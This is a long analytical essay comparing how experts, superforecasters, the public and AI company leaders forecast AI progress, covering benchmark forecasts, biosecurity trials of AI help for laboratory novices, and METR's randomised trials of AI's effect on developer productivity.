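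Models exceeded the panel's forecasts by more on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026, again more than most panellists expected. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In the panel's first surveys, 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected models to saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030.

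Todd attributes his low forecasts to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between it and the older one, but the faster trend continued. He also expected scores to keep rising by the same number of points, whereas on a steady exponential trend a model that has gone from 2% to 4% would next reach about 8%, not 6%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

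An AI researcher could make either mistake as easily as an outsider. Avoiding them takes some knowledge of statistics and a habit of checking one's past forecasts, which Tetlock's superforecasters supposedly have. Yet the superforecasters made lower forecasts than the experts.

### The superforecasters catch up

By spring 2026 they no longer did so consistently. LEAP asked its panellists in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how much AI would matter by 2040. They answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (a technology of the century) and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average estimate rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the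 superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months.

Superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did, which could mean that they respond better to evidence. But their earlier forecasts were also further off. They had caught up in a similar way on the MATH benchmark in 2022, after hearing about Minerva. Nobody can yet say which group is right about 2040.

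On some later questions, superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts. One question was about the longest software task that an AI model can complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a human expert. Another question was about ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters.

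| LEAP question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's measure by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Year METR's measure reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 | Open |
| Year AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 | Roughly level by July 2026 |

Panellists answered the first two questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The record was 1.5 hours for most of that time, until METR published a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress expected for the year had happened before the survey closed.

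The ForecastBench question asked when AI would outperform superforecasters, so the superforecasters were the domain experts. They gave the earliest date and came closest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI entry was about as accurate as the superforecasters, with a difference well within what chance could produce. That is parity, not the outright win the question asked about. Individual forecasters did not always expect this so early. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He thinks this was probably true then, but now thinks the machines are close. In the meantime he has become closer to AI himself, through work with a company that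 makes AI forecasters.

The most striking change from 2022 is in the panel's forecasts of harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and experts gave 62%. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about one-eighth of the AI experts'. A superforecaster could consistently expect the smaller event and doubt that AI will cause extinction, but the generalists on this panel were not relaxed about AI.

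### Two disputes over what the panel said

Some of LEAP's best-known results come from questions that are easy to misread. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would, for example, outcompete any human software engineer. But the survey had asked what share of the panel would say in December 2030 that the world most closely resembled that scenario. Readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, an analyst who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be nearly certain that the candidate will win. The institute corrected its wording in November 2025, and now describes the 23% as a forecast of how other panellists will vote. The figure had been one of the main ones the institute used to show that experts expect slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do, so the evidence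 for that contrast is weaker than it first looked.

The other dispute concerned the ForecastBench dates. The institute's summary had called superforecasters the most "bullish" group on automated forecasting. Good Judgment, which employs many of them, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that this misrepresented their reasons. Superforecasters had pointed out that the human scores dated from 2024, that many questions were about weather, sports or financial prices, and that with new AI entries every two weeks, one was bound to get lucky eventually. Many expected AI to win early because they thought the test favoured it, and they did not think the win would mean much.

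Good Judgment's objection is sound, although the company sells superforecasters' work and so has an obvious reason to play down a machine's victory. Two people who forecast the same date for AI passing a test may disagree completely about what the test measures.

### Forecasters who already expected a great deal

At about the time of the researchers' 2054 estimate, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited its readers to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents were self-selected. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research organisation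 that tracks AI progress, compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 equals a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
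| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasts were far better than LEAP's on FrontierMath. The AI Digest's readers expected 40% by the end of 2025, while Todd, more than half a year later, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. The readers had some help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model soon after the survey opened. The model raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% and the SWE-bench record from 55% to 72%. The organisers added these scores to the survey some weeks later, but many people who follow such news would have known them already. LEAP's panellists also knew the scores and still guessed lower.

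The revenue forecasts were much less accurate. Annualised revenue is the current monthly rate multiplied by twelve, and the companies' combined figure grew about 4.8 times in a year. Many respondents had extrapolated a trend of two- to threefold growth. The survey's starting figure was also out of date because it relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Even people who expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else underestimated revenue.

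The survey also asked about risk directly. OpenAI rated how dangerous its models were in several areas, from low to critical, and respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise during 2025. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show much, and the outcome depended on how OpenAI graded its own models. Still, the respondents were interested in AI and unusually worried about it, and they gave the lowest probability to an increase in the area that sounds most dangerous.

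The respondents' written reasons help explain why their forecasts missed. Many argued that a model was unlikely to invent a truly new kind of weapon. But OpenAI would also raise a model's risk rating if it gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training in the field, and its models met this second condition. Some respondents also thought OpenAI would be reluctant to admit to the higher risk.

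### AI 2027 and the heads of AI companies

The boldest detailed forecast of the period came from the AI Futures Project, a small group whose leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and then become far more capable than people. The group has since assessed its own forecast and estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario. At 75%, a year of the scenario takes sixteen months. Todd therefore ranks it among the most accurate forecasts.

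*AI 2027* underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. It overestimated other changes. In its version of 2026, China's government merges the country's AI projects, which did not happen, and the group's worst numerical error was to expect too much public concern about AI, as the AI Digest's respondents also did. The group grades its own work and chooses which measures to count, and its latest grading left out the predictions for 2025 that it had checked before. The group wrote the scenario as its single most likely course of events, but its median dates for the same milestones were later than the scenario's.

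Todd thinks the heads of AI companies were the only group that mostly overestimated progress, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months happened in six to eighteen. By that rule, events took up to three times as long as they predicted, while AI researchers' estimate of the time needed to solve a Millennium problem was about seventeen times too long. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

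Yet AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent public predictions, shows a much poorer record for company leaders. By August 2026 it had settled five forecasts, and only one had come true, a prediction of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. Three of the misses were predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and by Elon Musk of xAI that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fourth miss was an older prediction about radiologists.

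The two records differ mainly in how they treat lateness. A prediction that comes true eight months after its deadline is a miss in the Ledger but a near miss by Todd's standard. Todd's standard may be fair to Amodei's and Altman's predictions, but AI smarter than any human had still not arrived most of a year after Musk's deadline. Todd also allows forecasts to be off by a factor of three, so longer forecasts can be later. A six-month forecast could take a year and a half, which many planners could accept, but a five-year forecast could take fifteen years, which they could not.

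Neither record is a fair sample. The Ledger collects the loudest claims, which tend to be the boldest and so the most likely to fail. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and he had a stake in the result. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that artificial general intelligence might well arrive by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype, so a finding that almost everyone underestimated AI helps his case. He does list his own errors, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 that may prove too high. He also reports on five of his panel forecasts, and the fact that two were badly wrong is evidence that he doesn't only want to look right.

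Company leaders rarely attach probabilities to their claims, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. LEAP's panellists do give probabilities, and the institute plans to score each group as its questions come due. The reports on its fourth and eighth rounds compare forecasts with results question by question, without overall accuracy scores for the groups. For now, the ranking of the five groups depends largely on which examples one chooses.

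### More accurate, or more bullish?

On benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, the groups that expected more were nearly always more accurate. The public expected the least and did worst, usually followed by superforecasters, then experts, then readers of the AI Digest. The groups' optimism about AI progress rose in the same order, so these questions cannot show whether the better forecasters understood AI or were only more optimistic about it. As in the tournament, most of the questions also depended on a single factor, in this case whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue.

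Questions on which AI moved slowly are a better test, because on those optimism makes forecasts less accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench and predicted more than three times the actual level of public concern. Amodei, Altman and Musk were wrong about 2025. The bullish groups therefore look much less impressive on questions about what happens in the world than on questions about how models perform on tests. Revenue is a large exception, since it measures use and still grew faster than any of them forecast.

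The heads of AI companies see results from unreleased models before outsiders do, which is probably why their dates for new abilities were off by months when others' were off by years. But they also have shares to sell and staff to recruit, and they would have made the same confident predictions, wrongly, if progress had been slow for a few years.

Epoch AI divided respondents to the AI Digest survey into those who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group made bolder benchmark forecasts. The second group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference was no larger than chance would explain. All the respondents were fairly bullish, so the result may not hold for the whole population. Among people who followed AI closely, though, knowing how soon someone expected human-level machines would not have helped identify whose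 forecasts for the next year to trust.

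## Virologists and generalist forecasters on what AI adds in the laboratory

Of the three dangers that the AI Digest's readers rated, they most underestimated AI's help with weapons such as biological ones. Security researchers fear that a chatbot could coach an amateur through making a dangerous virus, which normally takes years of training or an experienced colleague nearby. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked biologists, biosecurity specialists and superforecasters for numerical estimates related to this risk. Both times, results that could be compared with some of the estimates came out within months. Closeness here means professional knowledge of biology or biosecurity, because the institute chose its experts for that and not for knowledge of AI.

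### A virology test that AI passed years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, reports the answers of 46 experts and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting. The first survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Some were on the faculty of leading molecular biology laboratories, and others worked at think tanks.

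In one question, the institute asked when AI would do as well as the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark on finding out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. Most respondents, experts and generalists alike, expected this after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that had helped create the test, found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, already matched a top team. Luca Righetti notes in a February 2026 post for METR that o3 also beat 94% of individual virologists on questions from their own specialties.

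Virologists were well placed to judge how hard the questions were, but the forecast depended mostly on how fast AI was improving at hard questions of every kind, and they had no special insight into that. OpenAI had announced o3, the model that would prove most respondents wrong, in December 2024, so it was already in the news while they were answering. But the generalists read the same news and did no better, so distance from AI can't be the whole explanation.

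The institute also asked how likely a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. If AI matched the top virology team by early 2026, the median rose to 1.5%, and the generalists' answers were similar.

The 1.5% is hard to interpret because a more alarming assumption produced a lower number. When the institute asked the experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, their median was 1.25%. Amateurs who can make influenza are surely closer to causing an epidemic than a model that does well on a test. The experts may have taken an early pass on the test as a sign that AI as a whole was moving much faster than they had thought, or the two medians may be too noisy to compare. The experts did think the danger was manageable. In the influenza scenario, their median fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented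 users from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

### A trial with 153 beginners

A model's high score on a test about laboratory work doesn't show that a beginner using it can do the work. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a randomised trial to find out whether beginners with AI help could do such work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots).

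Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. All received four hours of training in using AI. Active Site then randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the filters against dangerous biology switched off. Participants worked in the laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. They had goals and equipment but no instructions, and they could not ask a person for help.

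Three core tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The scientists who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks. With so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have reversed the order, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges. The full programme also included a warm-up and a measuring task, and the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

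Hong and colleagues also pooled data from all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplied a beginner's chance of completing the three core tasks by about 1.3, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.35. These results are consistent with a modest benefit or none, but not with a fivefold benefit.

### Who predicted the result

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the share of participants in each group who would complete all three tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median predictions with the outcome. The table also shows the success rates that Active Site assumed when calculating how many people to recruit.

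| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Biosecurity experts | between virologists and superforecasters | between virologists and superforecasters |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists expected about 23 people in the internet group and 31 in the AI group to succeed. The superforecasters expected about 6 and 12. The actual numbers were 5 and 4.

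The superforecasters were almost exactly right about beginners with only the internet but wrong about beginners with AI, though less wrong than the others. If the true success rate had been 16%, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes only about three times in a thousand.

The ranking of the forecasters is less certain than the table suggests. Seventeen virologists are a small sample, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. The closest to significance was the gap between the virologists' 40% for the AI group and everyone else's 20%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6.5% of the time. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly redrew their samples at random, the order of the three groups stayed the same in more than three-quarters of the redraws. They call this robust, but the order could have differed in up to a quarter of them.

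A score over all 12 questions whose answers are now known gives somewhat stronger evidence. The most accurate fifth of the forecasters were 10 superforecasters, 5 biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy had nothing to do with profession, a group of 15 drawn at random from these 77 people would contain no virologist only about 1.5% of the time. Parry and colleagues chose the cut-off at a fifth somewhat arbitrarily, and another might have included a virologist. Still, the virologists probably predicted this trial worse than the generalists, even though they knew at least as much about the work as anyone else in the survey.

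The virologists were mostly wrong about how well beginners would do with the internet alone, however, and much less wrong about how much AI would help. Their forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it imply that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.33, almost exactly the estimate from Hong and colleagues' pooled model. The superforecasters' figures imply that it doubles the chance, and the whole panel's imply slightly more. Dividing one median by another is a crude way to infer what people believed, and the trial measured the effect too imprecisely to show which group was most accurate. But if the virologists had known how few beginners would succeed with the internet alone, their forecast for the AI group might have been the best.

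### Why experts might misjudge beginners

Experienced virologists may expect too much of newcomers because they have forgotten how hard laboratory work was to learn. They may no longer notice the skill it takes to keep cells free of contamination or to recognize unhealthy cells at a glance. The trial offers a partial check on this explanation, because some of its tasks required more hands-on skill than others.

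Beginners did much better than expected at growing cells, the task biologists usually think one has to learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group succeeded, which Hong and colleagues take as a challenge to the belief that the task depends on hands-on know-how. If experts had forgotten how hard manual skill is to acquire, beginners should have done worse than expected at this task. They fell short instead on the other two core tasks, at which only 18% and 12% of the internet group succeeded. Both had looked easier in Active Site's pilot tests and to the experts it consulted.

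Later work on the DNA task suggests that much of the trouble arose before the lab work began. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Participants first had to choose, at a computer, which of the supplied materials to combine and by what method. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 who reached this step as choosing correctly, but many of them had asked for several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 of the 60 made choices that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The AI models had often given wrong advice.

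The 41% is probably higher than what the others would have achieved with better advice, because people who got the choices right were likely also more skilled or careful at the bench. SecureBio also has a professional interest in the view that AI makes amateurs more dangerous. Even so, about half of the beginners in the recount got decisions wrong that a molecular biologist makes almost without noticing. So the forgetting explanation may be right in a different form, in which experts remember how hard the manual work is but forget that it also involves decisions.

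Two other explanations don't depend on forgetting. First, the beginners virologists know are mostly students in their own laboratories, who chose the subject and can ask colleagues for help, whereas the trial's beginners had nobody to ask. Second, anyone who completed all three tasks had also completed the hardest one, so a forecast for all three shouldn't exceed the forecast for the hardest. A forecast that 30% of the internet group would complete all three implied that at least 30% would produce the virus, but only 12% did. Breaking the question into steps, as superforecasters are supposed to do, would have helped here.

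### Good answers need good questions

The same kinds of expert who had underrated AI's test scores overrated what beginners would achieve with it. They may have overcorrected. The news that o3 had matched a top team came out between the two surveys, and it gave anyone surprised by how good AI was at virology a reason to raise their next forecast.

AI does help beginners a great deal when the work is answering questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people without biological training a series of difficult problems to solve at a computer. With AI they were about four times as accurate as with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models working alone often did better than the beginners using them.

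In the DNA task, the models failed to help beginners with a step done entirely on a screen, which doesn't fit the idea that AI helps with thinking but not with handwork. AI's usefulness seems to depend on who formulates the question. Experts write benchmark questions in the right terms and include the relevant facts, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to work out what to ask and then whether to believe the answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models did much worse when the prompt was poor.

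This could mislead an expert who tries a chatbot for an afternoon. The expert asks informed questions, spots the bad answers and comes away impressed, with little idea of how much the same model would help an undergraduate. That would explain some of the high forecasts for the AI group, but not the virologists' 30% forecast for the group without AI.

Between the second week and the last of the eight-week study, beginners who used AI daily came to think it was helping them less, while those in the internet group, who were denied it, became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. The AI users were nearer the truth about the final result, but they may have underrated the help they got in growing cells, where they succeeded about six days sooner than the internet group. No participant could see how the other group was doing.

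### Experts predicting experiments in another field

Like virologists, other specialists have predicted experiments no better than people with less relevant knowledge. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academics who study decision-making to forecast the results of an experiment in which people pressed two keys on a keyboard as fast as they could. The experiment compared 15 schemes of pay and encouragement. DellaVigna and Pope also asked students and other non-experts to make the same forecasts.

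The experts forecast the results better than the non-experts but were no better at ranking the 15 schemes. Experts with higher academic rank, more citations, a more closely related field or more experience of the setting were no more accurate than the other experts. This resembles Tetlock's political study, where some knowledge helped but being closer to the subject did not help further. In Chicago Booth's *Devin G. Pope Says Expert Advice Isn’t Always Better*, Pope says he has long worried about his own ability to forecast research.

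The keyboard experts' average forecast came close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. By contrast, the median forecast of all 77 people in the Active Site survey was 27% for the AI group, which was further from the truth than the superforecasters' median alone. Averaging cancels errors that fall on both sides of the truth, and most people in this survey erred on the same side. The keyboard experts also had decades of similar experiments to draw on, whereas nobody had run a laboratory trial of this kind on such a scale before. Hong and colleagues add that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science too, so some of the error may have had nothing to do with AI or biology.

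The virologists also differed from the software developers who have forecast the results of an AI trial they took part in, because the virologists were predicting how well strangers would do virology work.

### Newer models

The trial tested models that are now more than a year old, and four new ones came out while it was running. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. If all 60 people who reached the DNA task had made workable choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed it instead of 12. That estimate is generous, for the reason already given, and they would still have had to produce the virus.

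Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with these models. In November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work, and they thought larger gains were possible. The first trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti, who helped run it, has called for new trials every six months and thinks the main obstacle is finding people able to organise them. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), published in September 2026, covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that professional scientists use AI heavily but still get less help from it in the laboratory than at their desks.

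The institute already has forecasts for a repeat of the study. Before learning the 2025 result, the panel expected 27% of an AI group to complete the three tasks with 2025 models. After learning it, the same people expected 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. They may have lowered their forecasts too much, given how often forecasters have underestimated what a new model could do. But the low success rate owed a lot to the difficulty of the tasks and to the eight-week limit, which better models would not remove.

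### What the result did to estimates of risk

Parry and colleagues also asked each forecaster for the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%. A quarter of the panel said 0.005% or less, and another quarter said 1% or more, at least 200 times as much. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best had a slightly lower median, 0.18%, but that gap was tiny compared with the disagreement within the panel. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on near-term questions was just as weakly related to how worried forecasters were.

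Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the median among the most accurate forecasters fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The estimates also moved closer together, which Parry and colleagues interpret as growing consensus. But the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, and people often move towards a group's opinion without learning anything about the subject.

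A change of a third is a reasonable response to one trial that was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The panel's answers to hypothetical questions were similarly proportionate. Its median estimate of the risk would be 0.7% if a repeat trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, against 5% of the internet group, and 1.3% if half of the beginners succeeded.

The earlier survey gives a reason to doubt such hypothetical answers. Its experts had put the yearly risk for 2028 at 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. AI did so, and the second panel, asked afterwards about the same year and a slightly broader kind of disaster, still put the risk at 0.3%. The panels were made up of different people, and the second may have been counting on safeguards, which the first had expected to remove most of the added risk. But people may also be poor at predicting how they will react to news. A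 government that planned to tighten its rules once experts' risk estimates rose fivefold would have seen no rise, even though AI had passed the test.

Even a perfect forecast of this trial would answer only part of the question. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. It also studied beginners, and the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that they are the wrong people to focus on, because what AI adds to trained biologists matters more for the worst outcomes. But Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience offers little protection, because the simplest route to misuse takes only basic skills. They and their co-authors at SecureBio have about 60 years of laboratory work between them.

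Their view is close to the one implied by the virologists' 30%. The trial is evidence against it, but participants had only eight weeks and no teacher, so the trial does not show what a beginner could manage in a year. It also has no bearing on what a trained biologist could do with AI, which virologists should be able to judge better than they judged what undergraduates could do.

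## Software developers estimating their own gains from AI

Software developers have estimated how much time AI saves them in their own work. This ought to be easier than the virologists' task of predicting how strangers would manage in a laboratory, since many developers use AI for hours a day and find out within minutes whether its code runs. Closeness here means regular use of AI at work, and in the best-known study the developers were also unusually familiar with the projects they worked on.

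### The early-2025 trial

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and had each contributed about 1,500 changes. The projects were mature, averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for new work.

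Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and kept each to about two hours. The developer forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether the developer could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, and most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Otherwise, they worked without generative AI. They recorded their screens, submitted the finished work to the project, where another developer usually reviewed it, and reported how long the job had taken, including corrections. METR paid them $150 an hour.

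The developers defined the jobs before the coin toss, so using AI could not change what counted as a job. Studies that count lines of code lack this protection, because people can produce more lines with AI without getting more done.

The developers completed 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts to forecast the result.

| Who | Estimated change in time when developers could use AI |
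|---|---|
| 34 economists, beforehand | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, beforehand | 38% less |
| The 16 developers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The 16 developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more (plausible range 2% to 39% more) |

The developers were closest to the work, but they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, and taking part in the trial hardly corrected them. They knew roughly which jobs would be long. Their forecasts for individual jobs had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not (1 would be a perfect fit). But they misjudged AI's contribution, which they could not observe directly. They did each job only once, with AI or without it, and never learned how long the same job would have taken the other way.

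The economists and machine-learning experts, who were more distant from the work, missed the measured result by 57 or 58 percentage points, compared with 43 for the developers. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at leading AI companies, but the group did no better than the economists, so knowing about AI doesn't seem to have helped. METR had described the study to both groups in detail and offered most of them up to $50 for accuracy, but the penalty for errors was small. A forecast equal to the economists' average would still have earned about $18.

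The machine-learning experts may have relied too much on test scores. According to METR's *Notes*, a later check found that the maintainers of real projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. This gap between passing tests and being accepted would matter most in projects with strict reviewers, like those in the trial.

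Unlike in the biology trial, the people nearest to the work made the most accurate estimates. The developers overestimated less than the outside experts did, perhaps because they knew themselves as well as the tasks. But there were only 16 developers, and each group answered a differently worded question, so the ranking is weaker evidence than the fact that every group expected a gain.

### Why the work felt faster

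Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of the screen recordings, about ten seconds at a time. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They were also idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

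Of 20 possible causes of the slowdown, Becker and colleagues found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors share. Developers slowed down more on the jobs they knew best, which makes sense because experts have less to gain from help with familiar code. The evidence was mixed or unclear on nine other causes, including the possibility that developers traded speed for ease. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and a person who finishes a job less tired could easily believe it took less time.

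One participant, the sole active maintainer of the jsdom project, describes the experience on domenic.me. The maintainer did 19 jobs over about a month of weekends, nine of them with AI allowed. One job that should have taken 30 minutes took over four hours with AI. The AI didn't follow the project's conventions even with examples in neighbouring folders, so the maintainer had to keep checking its work and rewriting the prompts. For repetitive jobs, getting the AI to do everything became a kind of game, which was more fun than writing the code by hand but probably no faster. In hindsight, the maintainer thought AI had been "a drag on velocity, while subjectively feeling like a speedup".

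The maintainer first thought that the slow jobs might have taken even longer without AI. Nobody can check that for a single job, and believing it makes it easy to keep trusting the tool even after it has wasted an afternoon. The only way to find out is to assign many jobs at random to be done with or without AI and compare the average times.

Critics of the trial pointed out that only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and the developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. A stronger reservation is that the result applies to a narrow setting. Earlier experiments with simpler tasks set by researchers found gains of 21% and 56%, and Becker and colleagues thought AI might substantially speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

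### Developers who would not work without AI

AI tools have changed too much since the 2025 slowdown for that result to show what AI does for developers today. By August 2025, when METR started a second trial, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which write, run and correct code with little supervision. The second trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects (METR, 2026).

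The ten returning developers now took 18% less time on tasks when they could use AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect. METR still thinks the true gains were probably larger, because of the developers and tasks the trial left out.

Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some of the keenest users refused to join the study. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some jobs because they did not want to do them by hand. One told METR that they avoided jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20, in case they were randomly assigned to work without it. If that estimate was right, the study missed jobs on which AI would have saved 90% of the time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which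 gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each job took.

This argument for larger gains relies partly on the developers' own beliefs about which jobs AI would speed up most, and the first trial had shown how wrong such beliefs could be. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, checked these beliefs against the published data. AI cut the time developers took by 6% overall, by 12% on jobs where they had predicted it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The forecasts therefore contained some information, although TFD had looked for a cut-off that would show a large difference.

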